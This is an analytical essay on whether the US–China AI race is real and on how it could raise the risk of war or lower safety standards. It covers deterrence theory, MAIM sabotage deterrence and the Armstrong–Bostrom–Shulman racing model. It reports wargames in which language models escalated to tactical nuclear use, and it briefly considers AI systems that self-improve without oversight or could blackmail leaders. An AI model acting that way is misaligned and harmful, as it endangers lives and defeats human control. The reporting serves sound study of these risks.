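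Anthropic put its lead to use with Mythos Preview by giving the model to selected partners first, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities, and according to The Daily Signal it planned to do the same with smaller ones. Treasury Secretary Bessent later said the country needed to worry more about "resilience and defense" while racing to develop frontier AI. Even a lead of a few months is valuable for this purpose, provided the smaller banks finish patching before a rival's model can find the same vulnerabilities.

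## The view that the AI race is overstated

Supporters and opponents of racing often both assume that whoever builds superintelligence first might dominate everyone else. A third group doubts this and makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that AI has uses almost everywhere, so competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race. The second is that AI's effects spread only as fast as institutions change, which leaves time to adapt. The third is that China has mostly tried to put AI to wide use, while American companies and officials have had their own reasons to talk about a race.

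### No finish line

A general-purpose technology has uses throughout an economy, as electricity and the internet do. No country won an electricity race, because each gained according to how much it did with electricity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI isn't a specific weapon, but they accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could be part of the wider competition.

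Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* divides AI competition into four kinds. In a simple race, competitors try to reach a benchmark first, but the lead changes every month or so. An arms race depends on secrecy and denial, which work poorly for a technology that spreads so fast. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, and a platform race is an endless contest for users and developers. The article places the United States mainly in the simple race and the arms race, and China increasingly in the other two.

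This classification assumes that reaching a benchmark first brings no lasting advantage. People who think the race has a decisive prize disagree, because they expect the first AGI to improve itself until nobody can catch up. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, responds in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that even a brilliant system would need data and experiments to discover anything new, and that experiments take time.

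David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, points out in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that no memo will announce the arrival of AGI, and that one could argue some form of it already exists. That makes AGI a poor finish line, although a country could still gain a large advantage even if no one agreed on when that advantage began. Edelman also recalls that the United States rolled out 5G mobile networks widely, but its security officials despaired because the country relied on foreign hardware.

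### The pace of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal technology" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and foresee delays in organisations instead, although "normal technology" can sound like a prediction that AI won't matter much.

Kapoor and colleagues classify views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that view and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want AI to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, a position they call the "missing quadrant". In medicine, for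 example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether the trials could become faster too.

Slow adoption makes a lead in models less valuable. Suppose one country gets a new model six months before another, but its factories and hospitals need five years to make full use of it, while the second country's need four. The second country will finish six months earlier.

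The argument is weaker for harms that need only a few users. A hacker can try a new model the day it comes out, long before a hospital has written its purchasing rules, so society may have less time to prepare for attacks than to adopt beneficial uses. The argument would also weaken if AI took over AI research, because a laboratory can change how it works much faster than an economy can. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing that possibility. They see rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, but in their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Such results can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

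### What China is aiming for

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of a race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. China's later plans put more weight on using AI. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and Graylin describes its targets as 70% and later 90% adoption across industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also found no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, September 2026) still described Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

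Chinese spending is also low. Graylin puts it at $50 billion to $80 billion a year, compared with more than a trillion dollars in the United States. This is weaker evidence of what China wants, because its companies have fewer chips and less capital, and might spend little even if they wanted to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes their focus on other kinds of progress to constraints as well as government policy.

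Washington's offer of H200 chips is a better test, since the chips would have eased one of those constraints. Graylin says Beijing turned them down to protect the market for Chinese chipmakers, and concludes that it is not in a hurry to reach AGI. The refusal suggests that Beijing values independence more than a few months of progress. But a government preparing for a longer race that American export rules could not interrupt might have made the same choice.

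Graylin adds that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release, which suggests that China is not racing. But some of those checks concern political messaging, and a government can strictly control a model's output while wanting the model to be as capable as possible.

Other evidence from 2026 supports the view that there is a race. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were pursuing AI that improves itself. The next month, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reported an academic's warning that China must not lose and that decline might even affect its leverage over Taiwan. By November, according to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea".

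Opinion about China may be shifting too. In June, Kyle Chan of Brookings called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they took AI very seriously but mostly weren't fixated on AGI. Five months later, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies did believe in AGI, though not yet in superintelligence. Neither man had measured these beliefs, and a company's ambitions aren't the same as state policy. In October, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy and less control over technology in the AI race than in the nuclear arms race.

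### Who benefits from talk of a race

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. He also argues that many people who promote the story of a race with China stand to gain from it.

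Transformer's investigation, which draws on research he co-wrote, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such appeals, which is that a country should keep rules to a minimum because outrunning its adversary matters most.

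Officials have cited the AI race to support opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win by having the world run on its technology, and he preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips.

The story could still be true, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger, and Transformer accepts that some of the people spreading it are sincere. Edelman also complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. He thinks Americans often use the idea of a race to justify policies after the fact, but that in China the idea is more deeply built into politics and economics.

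### How a belief could start a race

These critics regard the story as a danger in itself because it could bring about the race it describes. Pieced together from their accounts, the process would have five steps:

1. American officials conclude that China is racing to AGI and that the winner will dominate the loser.
2. They restrict China's access to advanced chips, as they did in October 2022, and declare a race for global dominance, as the AI Action Plan did in July 2025.
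3. Beijing concludes that the United States wants to hold it back, and it supports Chinese suppliers. Graylin says that friends in the chip industry got calls from officials offering money the day after sanctions arrived, and that data centres later had to buy some Chinese chips.
4. People in China who favour caution lose influence. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant said that the Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails.
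5. Chinese companies and officials put more effort into frontier AI, and Americans take this as proof that they were right.

The evidence for the third and fourth steps is anecdotal, and the fifth is hard to attribute to American behaviour. Paul Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the prophecy already seemed to be fulfilling itself. Edelman is less sure. He thinks President Xi Jinping would have called for Chinese-made chips anyway, but wonders whether such a costly effort would have found enough support in Beijing without American pressure, and says we may never know.

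A small change in belief can start a race. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, with a score of 9 for racing alone, a country does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If alarming reports lower the United States' estimate of that chance from 60% to 40%, it races. China had intended to hold back as long as the United States did, but now it races too, and both countries score 1 instead of 10. The new estimate was wrong when the United States acted on it, but China's decision to race will seem to confirm it.

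### Replies to the sceptics

A technology can upset a military balance without being a weapon. If one country gets much more out of AI than its rivals, it can become richer and stronger overall. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. AI may also affect particular weapons, although the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

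States can also fear that a rival will win a prize that doesn't exist. Triolo agrees, and suspects that if Beijing or Washington believes the other side is ahead, that belief could matter more than the true balance. He and other critics of the race story hope that a more accurate picture of China would calm American fears. But a security dilemma can persist even when each side understands the other perfectly, because intentions can change faster than capabilities. An American official who knows China's plans for 2026 still can't know what a different leadership, with better chips, will want in 2030.

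Rapid progress is a particular problem for the argument about slow institutions. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect this within a decade. More than half of the surveyed researchers also saw at least an even chance that, within five years of that point, technology would advance over ten times faster. If these forecasts are right, a country that had concentrated on adoption could fall behind in a contest it had not meant to enter, and institutions everywhere would have much less time to adjust.

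### What the sceptics still fear

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They also want society to become more resilient, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down is safer from an AI-enabled cyberattack, no matter who built the model. The hospital can also prepare without an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Resilience would probably help much less against a superintelligence that people couldn't control, and Kapoor and colleagues keep alignment as one defence among several.

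Graylin is more worried about hackers and terrorists than about an attack by the United States or China. He wants hotlines so that neither government mistakes a terrorist attack for an act of war, and safeguards in the machines that synthesise viruses and proteins, nearly all of which he says come from the two countries. He also wants them to warn each other about weaknesses in their banks and power grids. That would take a lot of trust, since a government could use the same information to plan an attack.

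Chan rejects the idea of a single race but would like the United States to keep its lead in a few narrow areas such as cyber operations. Like Anthropic, he worries that China might get a model as capable as Mythos first and test it on American defences.

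## Does AI competition make war more likely?

Nobody has yet fought a war over AI, so the argument that competition could cause one relies on theories about earlier rivalries. According to these theories, rivalry can lead to war in five ways. A state's defensive preparations can alarm its rival, governments can misjudge their relative strength, and leaders in a crisis can run out of time to think. A state may also fear that its nuclear weapons would not survive an attack, or expect to become so weak that it would rather fight now than later.

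### Defence that looks like attack

A security dilemma starts with an action that could be defensive or offensive. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid, so that engineers can repair them. The same model could find flaws in China's grid. Chinese officials can't tell which use the Americans have in mind, so they prepare for an attack by building a similar model. American officials see a new hacking tool, take it as a sign of hostility and speed up their own work. Neither government wanted a confrontation, but both are now better able to attack and have more reason to expect a confrontation.

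Sarah Kreps applies this reasoning to AI in a collection from the research organisation RAND, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states assume the worst when they can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Kreps thinks AI makes this problem worse, because the important progress happens in private code, data and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily inspect. Companies add to the confusion, because one might release an alarming model for commercial reasons and a rival government might suspect that officials were involved.

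A government can avoid the dilemma by choosing purely defensive measures, such as repairing its own software. This is harder with a general-purpose AI model, because a government can switch it from defense to attack without any change that satellites could see.

### Misjudging who is ahead

War destroys what both sides could have shared, so two governments that agree about their relative strength usually have a reason to settle. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. If both know that the odds are even, each expects 40 points from fighting (50 − 10), and any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is at least as good for both. But if each government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 points from fighting and refuses to accept less, which makes a settlement impossible because there are only 100 points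 to divide.

James Fearon set out this logic in 1995, long before anyone applied it to AI. Rendall and colleagues add that cyber operations complicate it, because one government may enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its military networks. The intruder would like to reveal its access to make its opponent back down, but the opponent would then repair the networks, so secret access that is useful in a war is a poor bargaining tool.

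AI could also correct misjudgements. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced systems might help monitor arms-control agreements and might be less prone than people to the emotions that distort decisions in a crisis. These benefits depend on leaders trusting the analysis when it contradicts their own views, and on rivals not having tampered with the data.

### Less time to decide

Leaders who receive AI-generated assessments within seconds may feel that they have to respond just as quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and so spend less time checking the information or listening to anyone who disagrees. This makes a false alarm more dangerous. An officer who has 20 minutes to assess a report of incoming missiles can telephone a radar station to check it, but an officer who has two minutes can do little more than decide whether to trust the warning.

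People under time pressure tend to defer to automated systems, even when those systems are wrong. The Federation also describes the opposite problem, in which operators who have seen a system fail ignore it when it is right. Constant reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to notice its mistakes. Several nuclear states have given assurances that humans will keep control of launch decisions, but a human who relies on software to determine whether an attack has begun has only partial control.

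Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If a machine does ten minutes of analysis in one, they gain nine minutes, provided that the rival's weapons and decisions haven't become faster too. Competition makes that condition hard to meet. An incident channel like the one the United States and China agreed on in 2026 could help explain an accident, but only if somebody uses it before the other side has acted.

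### Fear for nuclear forces

A nuclear state can deter an attack as long as it could retaliate with surviving weapons. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AI could end this deterrence only by making possible either an attack that destroyed all of an opponent's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that remained. He considers both unlikely.

The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same time. Suppose there are 100 such targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Better AI might improve the odds for each target, but the attack would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and other machines working as intended, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions.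 Fearon concludes that even a very capable system couldn't give a leader a reliable estimate of success.

The defender can also respond by deploying decoys, keeping bombers in the air, choosing routes at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Stopping missiles would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's cities in advance. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be one of the lesser problems.

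His argument also implies limits to what economic growth can achieve. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. An AI boom that made America several times richer wouldn't change that. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which strength counts. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the dispute. Nuclear weapons therefore make conquest unlikely, but they don't rule out a nuclear war over something like Taiwan.

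Even an unfounded fear of a disarming attack is dangerous, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. A government that wrongly thought its submarines had become detectable might build more weapons or keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice, and a false alarm would then be more likely to end in disaster. Fearon also warns that an arms race to restore lost confidence could be risky. Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Fearon about the technology, and suggest that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them.

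### Why a weakening state might attack

The commitment problem can lead to war even when both governments know exactly how strong each side is. Suppose a state would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, but its rival's progress in AI will reduce that chance to 20% tomorrow. As before, the prize is worth 100 points and each side loses 10 points by fighting.

| | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---:|---:|
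| Weakening state's chance of winning | 50% | 20% |
| What the weakening state expects from war | 40 | 10 |
| What the rising state expects from war | 40 | 70 |
| Most the weakening state can get by bargaining | 60 | 30 |

If the weakening state waits, the rising state can expect 70 from a war (80 − 10), so it won't accept less than 70 in a bargain. That leaves at most 30 for the weakening state, which can get 40 by fighting now, so the weakening state attacks.

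The attack is wasteful because the war destroys 20 points. If the rising state promised to give its opponent 45 tomorrow and keep 55, both would do better than the 40 they each expect from fighting now. But tomorrow the rising state will be strong enough to insist on 70, and nobody can force it to keep its promise.

The danger arises because the shift in power is worth 30 points, more than the 20 points the two states would together lose by fighting. With a smaller shift, peace is possible. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 35%, the rising state would expect 55 points from war and could offer up to 45 to avoid it, which is more than the 40 the declining state would get by fighting now.

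Greater losses from war have the same effect. If each side would lose 30 points in a war, fighting now would yield only 20 points, while bargaining tomorrow could yield up to 50. The losses from a nuclear war could easily exceed the value of the whole prize, so Fearon's argument about surviving weapons also matters here. Attacks that carry smaller losses for the attacker are more worrying, because a government might use covert sabotage to prevent a shift that would never justify an open war.

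The model also assumes that everyone sees the shift coming, but leaders may doubt that superintelligence is possible. If the shift doesn't happen, the weakening state can still get up to 60 tomorrow. Attacking is then better than even the most favourable bargains only if the state thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely. The model also leaves out compensation. A rising state could hand over something valuable today that it couldn't easily take back, or share the technology to make the shift smaller. Disagreements within governments are also missing from the model, as is the possibility that an attack would only delay the rival's progress.

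States have launched preventive wars because they feared a rival's rise, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI would provoke one soon. Drawing partly on a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's AI programme. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a feared shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves, since that evidence could both convince leaders to take superintelligence seriously and tempt them to attack.

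Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI systems might enable countries to make binding commitments, which would remove the cause of the problem. Nobody has yet built such a system, and both governments would have to trust it before the shift in power took place.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to use the temptation to attack as a source of stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which either of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being attacked.

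Each state would spy on its rivals' AI projects and tell those rivals what kinds of work it considered dangerous. The main example of such work is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. A state that detected one would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. A government that expected this response would hold back from such work, and its rivals would have no reason to attack.

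*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime might arise by default, because states might interfere with a rival's development of advanced AI for fear that the rival would gain an advantage from it or lose control of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that frontier projects are easy targets because their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In discussing Ukraine and Iran, the Federation of American Scientists notes that data centres have already become wartime targets.

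Critics mainly object that nobody can say when a rival has crossed the line. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He argues that a better programming assistant is also a better AI researcher, so automated research may arrive gradually, with no clear starting point. Developers can't always predict what their own models will be able to do, and foreign spies know even less. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

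With poor information, a state might miss a project that gives its rival dominance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains. Even good intelligence agencies could often make the second mistake. If ten of 200 large AI projects were dangerous, and agencies correctly flagged 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, they would raise nine true alarms and 19 false ones.

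Sabotage might also accomplish too little. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a model can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In a commentary on the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the related objection that a state threatened with sabotage may as well try, because giving up would also lose it the project. In an invented example where success is worth 100 points and both giving up and suffering sabotage are worth zero, a 30% chance of evading sabotage makes the attempt worth 30. Deterring the attempt would require some further punishment, which would bring the two states closer to war.

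The threat of sabotage might also not be credible. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, notes that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American AI project would have to take that into account, and might decide that American dominance was the smaller danger. In nuclear deterrence, each side can usually see an attack coming, knows who launched it and can be confident that its response will get through. Wildeford and Delaney find these conditions missing or uncertain for AI.

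Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is mistaken, because MAIM calls for disrupting a dangerous project before it succeeds. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody knows who carried it out, and can be useful even if it only causes delay. They also deny that deterrence requires a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. To the objection that spies would not have enough time, they reply that most projections expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence.

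The strongest argument for the proposal is that many of these dangers would exist without it. A government that feared a rival's AI might sabotage it anyway, and the sabotage would be less dangerous if both sides had already discussed the limits. The comparison with Iran is less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with and China has hundreds.

### Hardening or staying vulnerable

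Critics of MAIM disagree about what to do instead. Abecassis wants governments to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which spies and inspectors could detect more easily. That would mean stopping the development of advanced AI well before a recursion and losing some of its benefits for a time.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. The idea comes from the Cold War, when submarines reduced the pressure on leaders to launch their missiles early. If an attack can't destroy much, the enemy has less reason to strike and the target has less reason to panic. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience to threats of preventive war, and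 combines it with mutual restraint and assurances.

Hendrycks and Khoja take nearly the opposite view. They think hardening AI projects against sabotage could look like a bid for dominance, so they want projects to stay visible and vulnerable. The security dilemma gives some support to both positions. If a state protects its data centres while accepting inspections and limits on what it builds inside them, its rival may believe it only wants to defend itself. But if it protects them in secret during a sprint to superintelligence, the rival has good reason to worry that it will soon be too late to act.

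### Whether faster progress would bring clarity

Kreps argues that a fast transition to AGI might be safer than a slow one. She thinks the greatest danger comes in the years before AGI, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She expects this period to last 15 to 30 years unless development speeds up. She hopes that AGI, once it exists, will help leaders anticipate the consequences of their actions. It could, for example, estimate how a blockade would affect a rival country's politics, or how likely the rival would be to misread a military exercise. Governments could keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing such forecasts.

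The risk of war depends partly on how long the uncertain period lasts. If each year carried a 2% chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be 33% over 20 years but only 10% over five. Racing could shorten the period but also make each year more dangerous. If the annual chance rose to 8%, the chance of war over five years would be 34%, about the same as over 20 years at 2%.

Kreps's argument also assumes that governments and companies could follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training and the energy that data centres use. Yet she acknowledges that a state which reveals more than its rival may be at a disadvantage. Competitors therefore have a motive to hide the information that would make a fast transition safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, sees speed as a danger because it encourages developers to cut corners.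 The evidence for this concerns safety standards more than war, but a badly tested forecasting system could mislead both governments in the same crisis.

### Arms races and past wars

Researchers have studied arms races for decades without agreeing on whether they cause wars. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that involved an arms race, and in only three of the 71 that did not. But Wallace counted each pair of hostile states separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983, using another measure of military build-ups and combining pairs that belonged to the same war. In his results, only about a quarter of the disputes with a build-up on both sides led to war, and most of the wars had no such build-up before them.

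Even a strong correlation between arms races and war wouldn't show that arms races cause war. Two states that expect to fight will buy weapons, so hostility could cause both the arms race and the war. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War, but they had other quarrels. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never fought each other directly.

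Charles Glaser, a scholar of international security, argues that an arms race can sometimes be a state's best choice, even though many past races wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely. He says a race can be justified when attack is easier than defence, when a declining state faces a rising opponent, or when new technology makes a leading power's existing weapons obsolete. People who fear superintelligence think all three conditions could apply to AI. But much of the competition in AI isn't military, so we can learn little from past arms races about companies that sell chatbots and coding tools.

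### Simulated crises

Researchers have turned to simulations because there has been no AI war to study. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models of the time. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight fictional countries over 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

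Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed experiment, which he described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted what the opponent would do, announced its intentions and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to retreat.

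GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end, but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached. The result fits the worry about short decision times, though a deadline in a game differs from an early-warning alarm. A player who knows the game is about to end doesn't have to deal with its rival afterwards, as a real government would.

Games with human players provide a partial check. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same teams. The people and models broadly agreed on strategy but often chose different actions. In an earlier RAND game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons, and the speed of those weapons led to unintended escalation.

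Abecassis, by contrast, reports that in two tabletop exercises about the race to superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He calls the result stable but cautions that he has seen only a limited number of games. If real sabotage worked the same way, it might not start a war, but it also wouldn't produce the restraint that MAIM is meant to produce.

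These games can't show how likely a government is to start a war. Their designers decide which actions are available, what counts as winning and how much the players know. A language model doesn't fear for its family, answer to voters or have to persuade a reluctant general, and human players know that nobody will die. The 95% figure therefore applies only to three models in one game and can't be used to estimate the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis. The Federation of American Scientists adds that simulations may miss how opponents adapt, and that researchers have few if any real cases of AI-supported decisions near the nuclear threshold to check them against.

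The experiments with models are more informative about the advice officials might receive. A government that asked a similar system for options during a crisis might get a list that leaned towards escalation. Testers can check for that tendency before anyone relies on the system, but a model that passes a calm test may behave differently when an adversary feeds it false information.

### More software flaws

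Several of these routes to war involve cyberattacks, most of which depend on software flaws. Researchers and companies record tens of thousands of these flaws each year, and the total has been rising, but attackers exploit only a small share.

Even if attackers exploit the same share of recorded flaws each year, attacks will increase as the total grows. As an invented example, if attackers exploit 1% of recorded flaws and AI helps to double the yearly total from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they exploit would rise from 500 to 1,000. On the other hand, people trying to make software safer discover many of the flaws, and somebody can repair a flaw once it is recorded. Microsoft, for example, releases security updates every month.

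If AI finds software flaws faster than programmers can fix them, the backlog grows, and customers may take weeks more to install each update. Until they install it, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it.

Public counts of software flaws are a better guide to crime and routine security work than to preparations for war. Public databases leave out the most valuable flaws because governments keep them secret, and a single hidden way into a military command network could matter more than thousands of recorded bugs.

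## Does competition lower safety standards?

Several arguments against racing depend on the claim that developers in a hurry cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show that a developer might do so even if it fears an accident. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Later researchers adapted the idea to rival states.

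### Trading safety for speed

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, *µ*. The team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

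A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1 and 0.8, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The stronger team would like to be completely safe, but its score would then be zero, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.8 points to the weaker team, compared with 0.5 for letting its rival succeed. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety level until the weaker team no longer gains by overtaking it.

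That happens at a safety level of 0.4, which gives the leader a score of 0.6. To beat it, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 points on average. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking, and the race ends with a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would do better if the follower could credibly promise not to overtake. The leader could then be completely safe, which would raise its expected points from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5.

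In general, when two teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example rose to 1, the safety level would fall to 0.2. If enmity stayed at 0.5 and the gap grew to 0.5, the safety level would reach 1, which means complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the risk averaged over all possible random draws of the teams' capabilities. The table applies them to four races.

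| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Each row changes one condition from the row above. A higher maximum capability makes capability more important and corner-cutting less so, because a team can never gain more than one point of score by dropping its precautions. More hostility raises the risk, and so does adding three teams. But extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and the maximum is high, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

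The effect of information is less intuitive. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' are the most careful, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the top two are close. "Racing to the Precipice" argued in 2013 that AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers now publish benchmark scores within days of one another.

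The model assumes that precautions slow a team down. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable, so a team would have reason to do it even in a race.

### When luck matters

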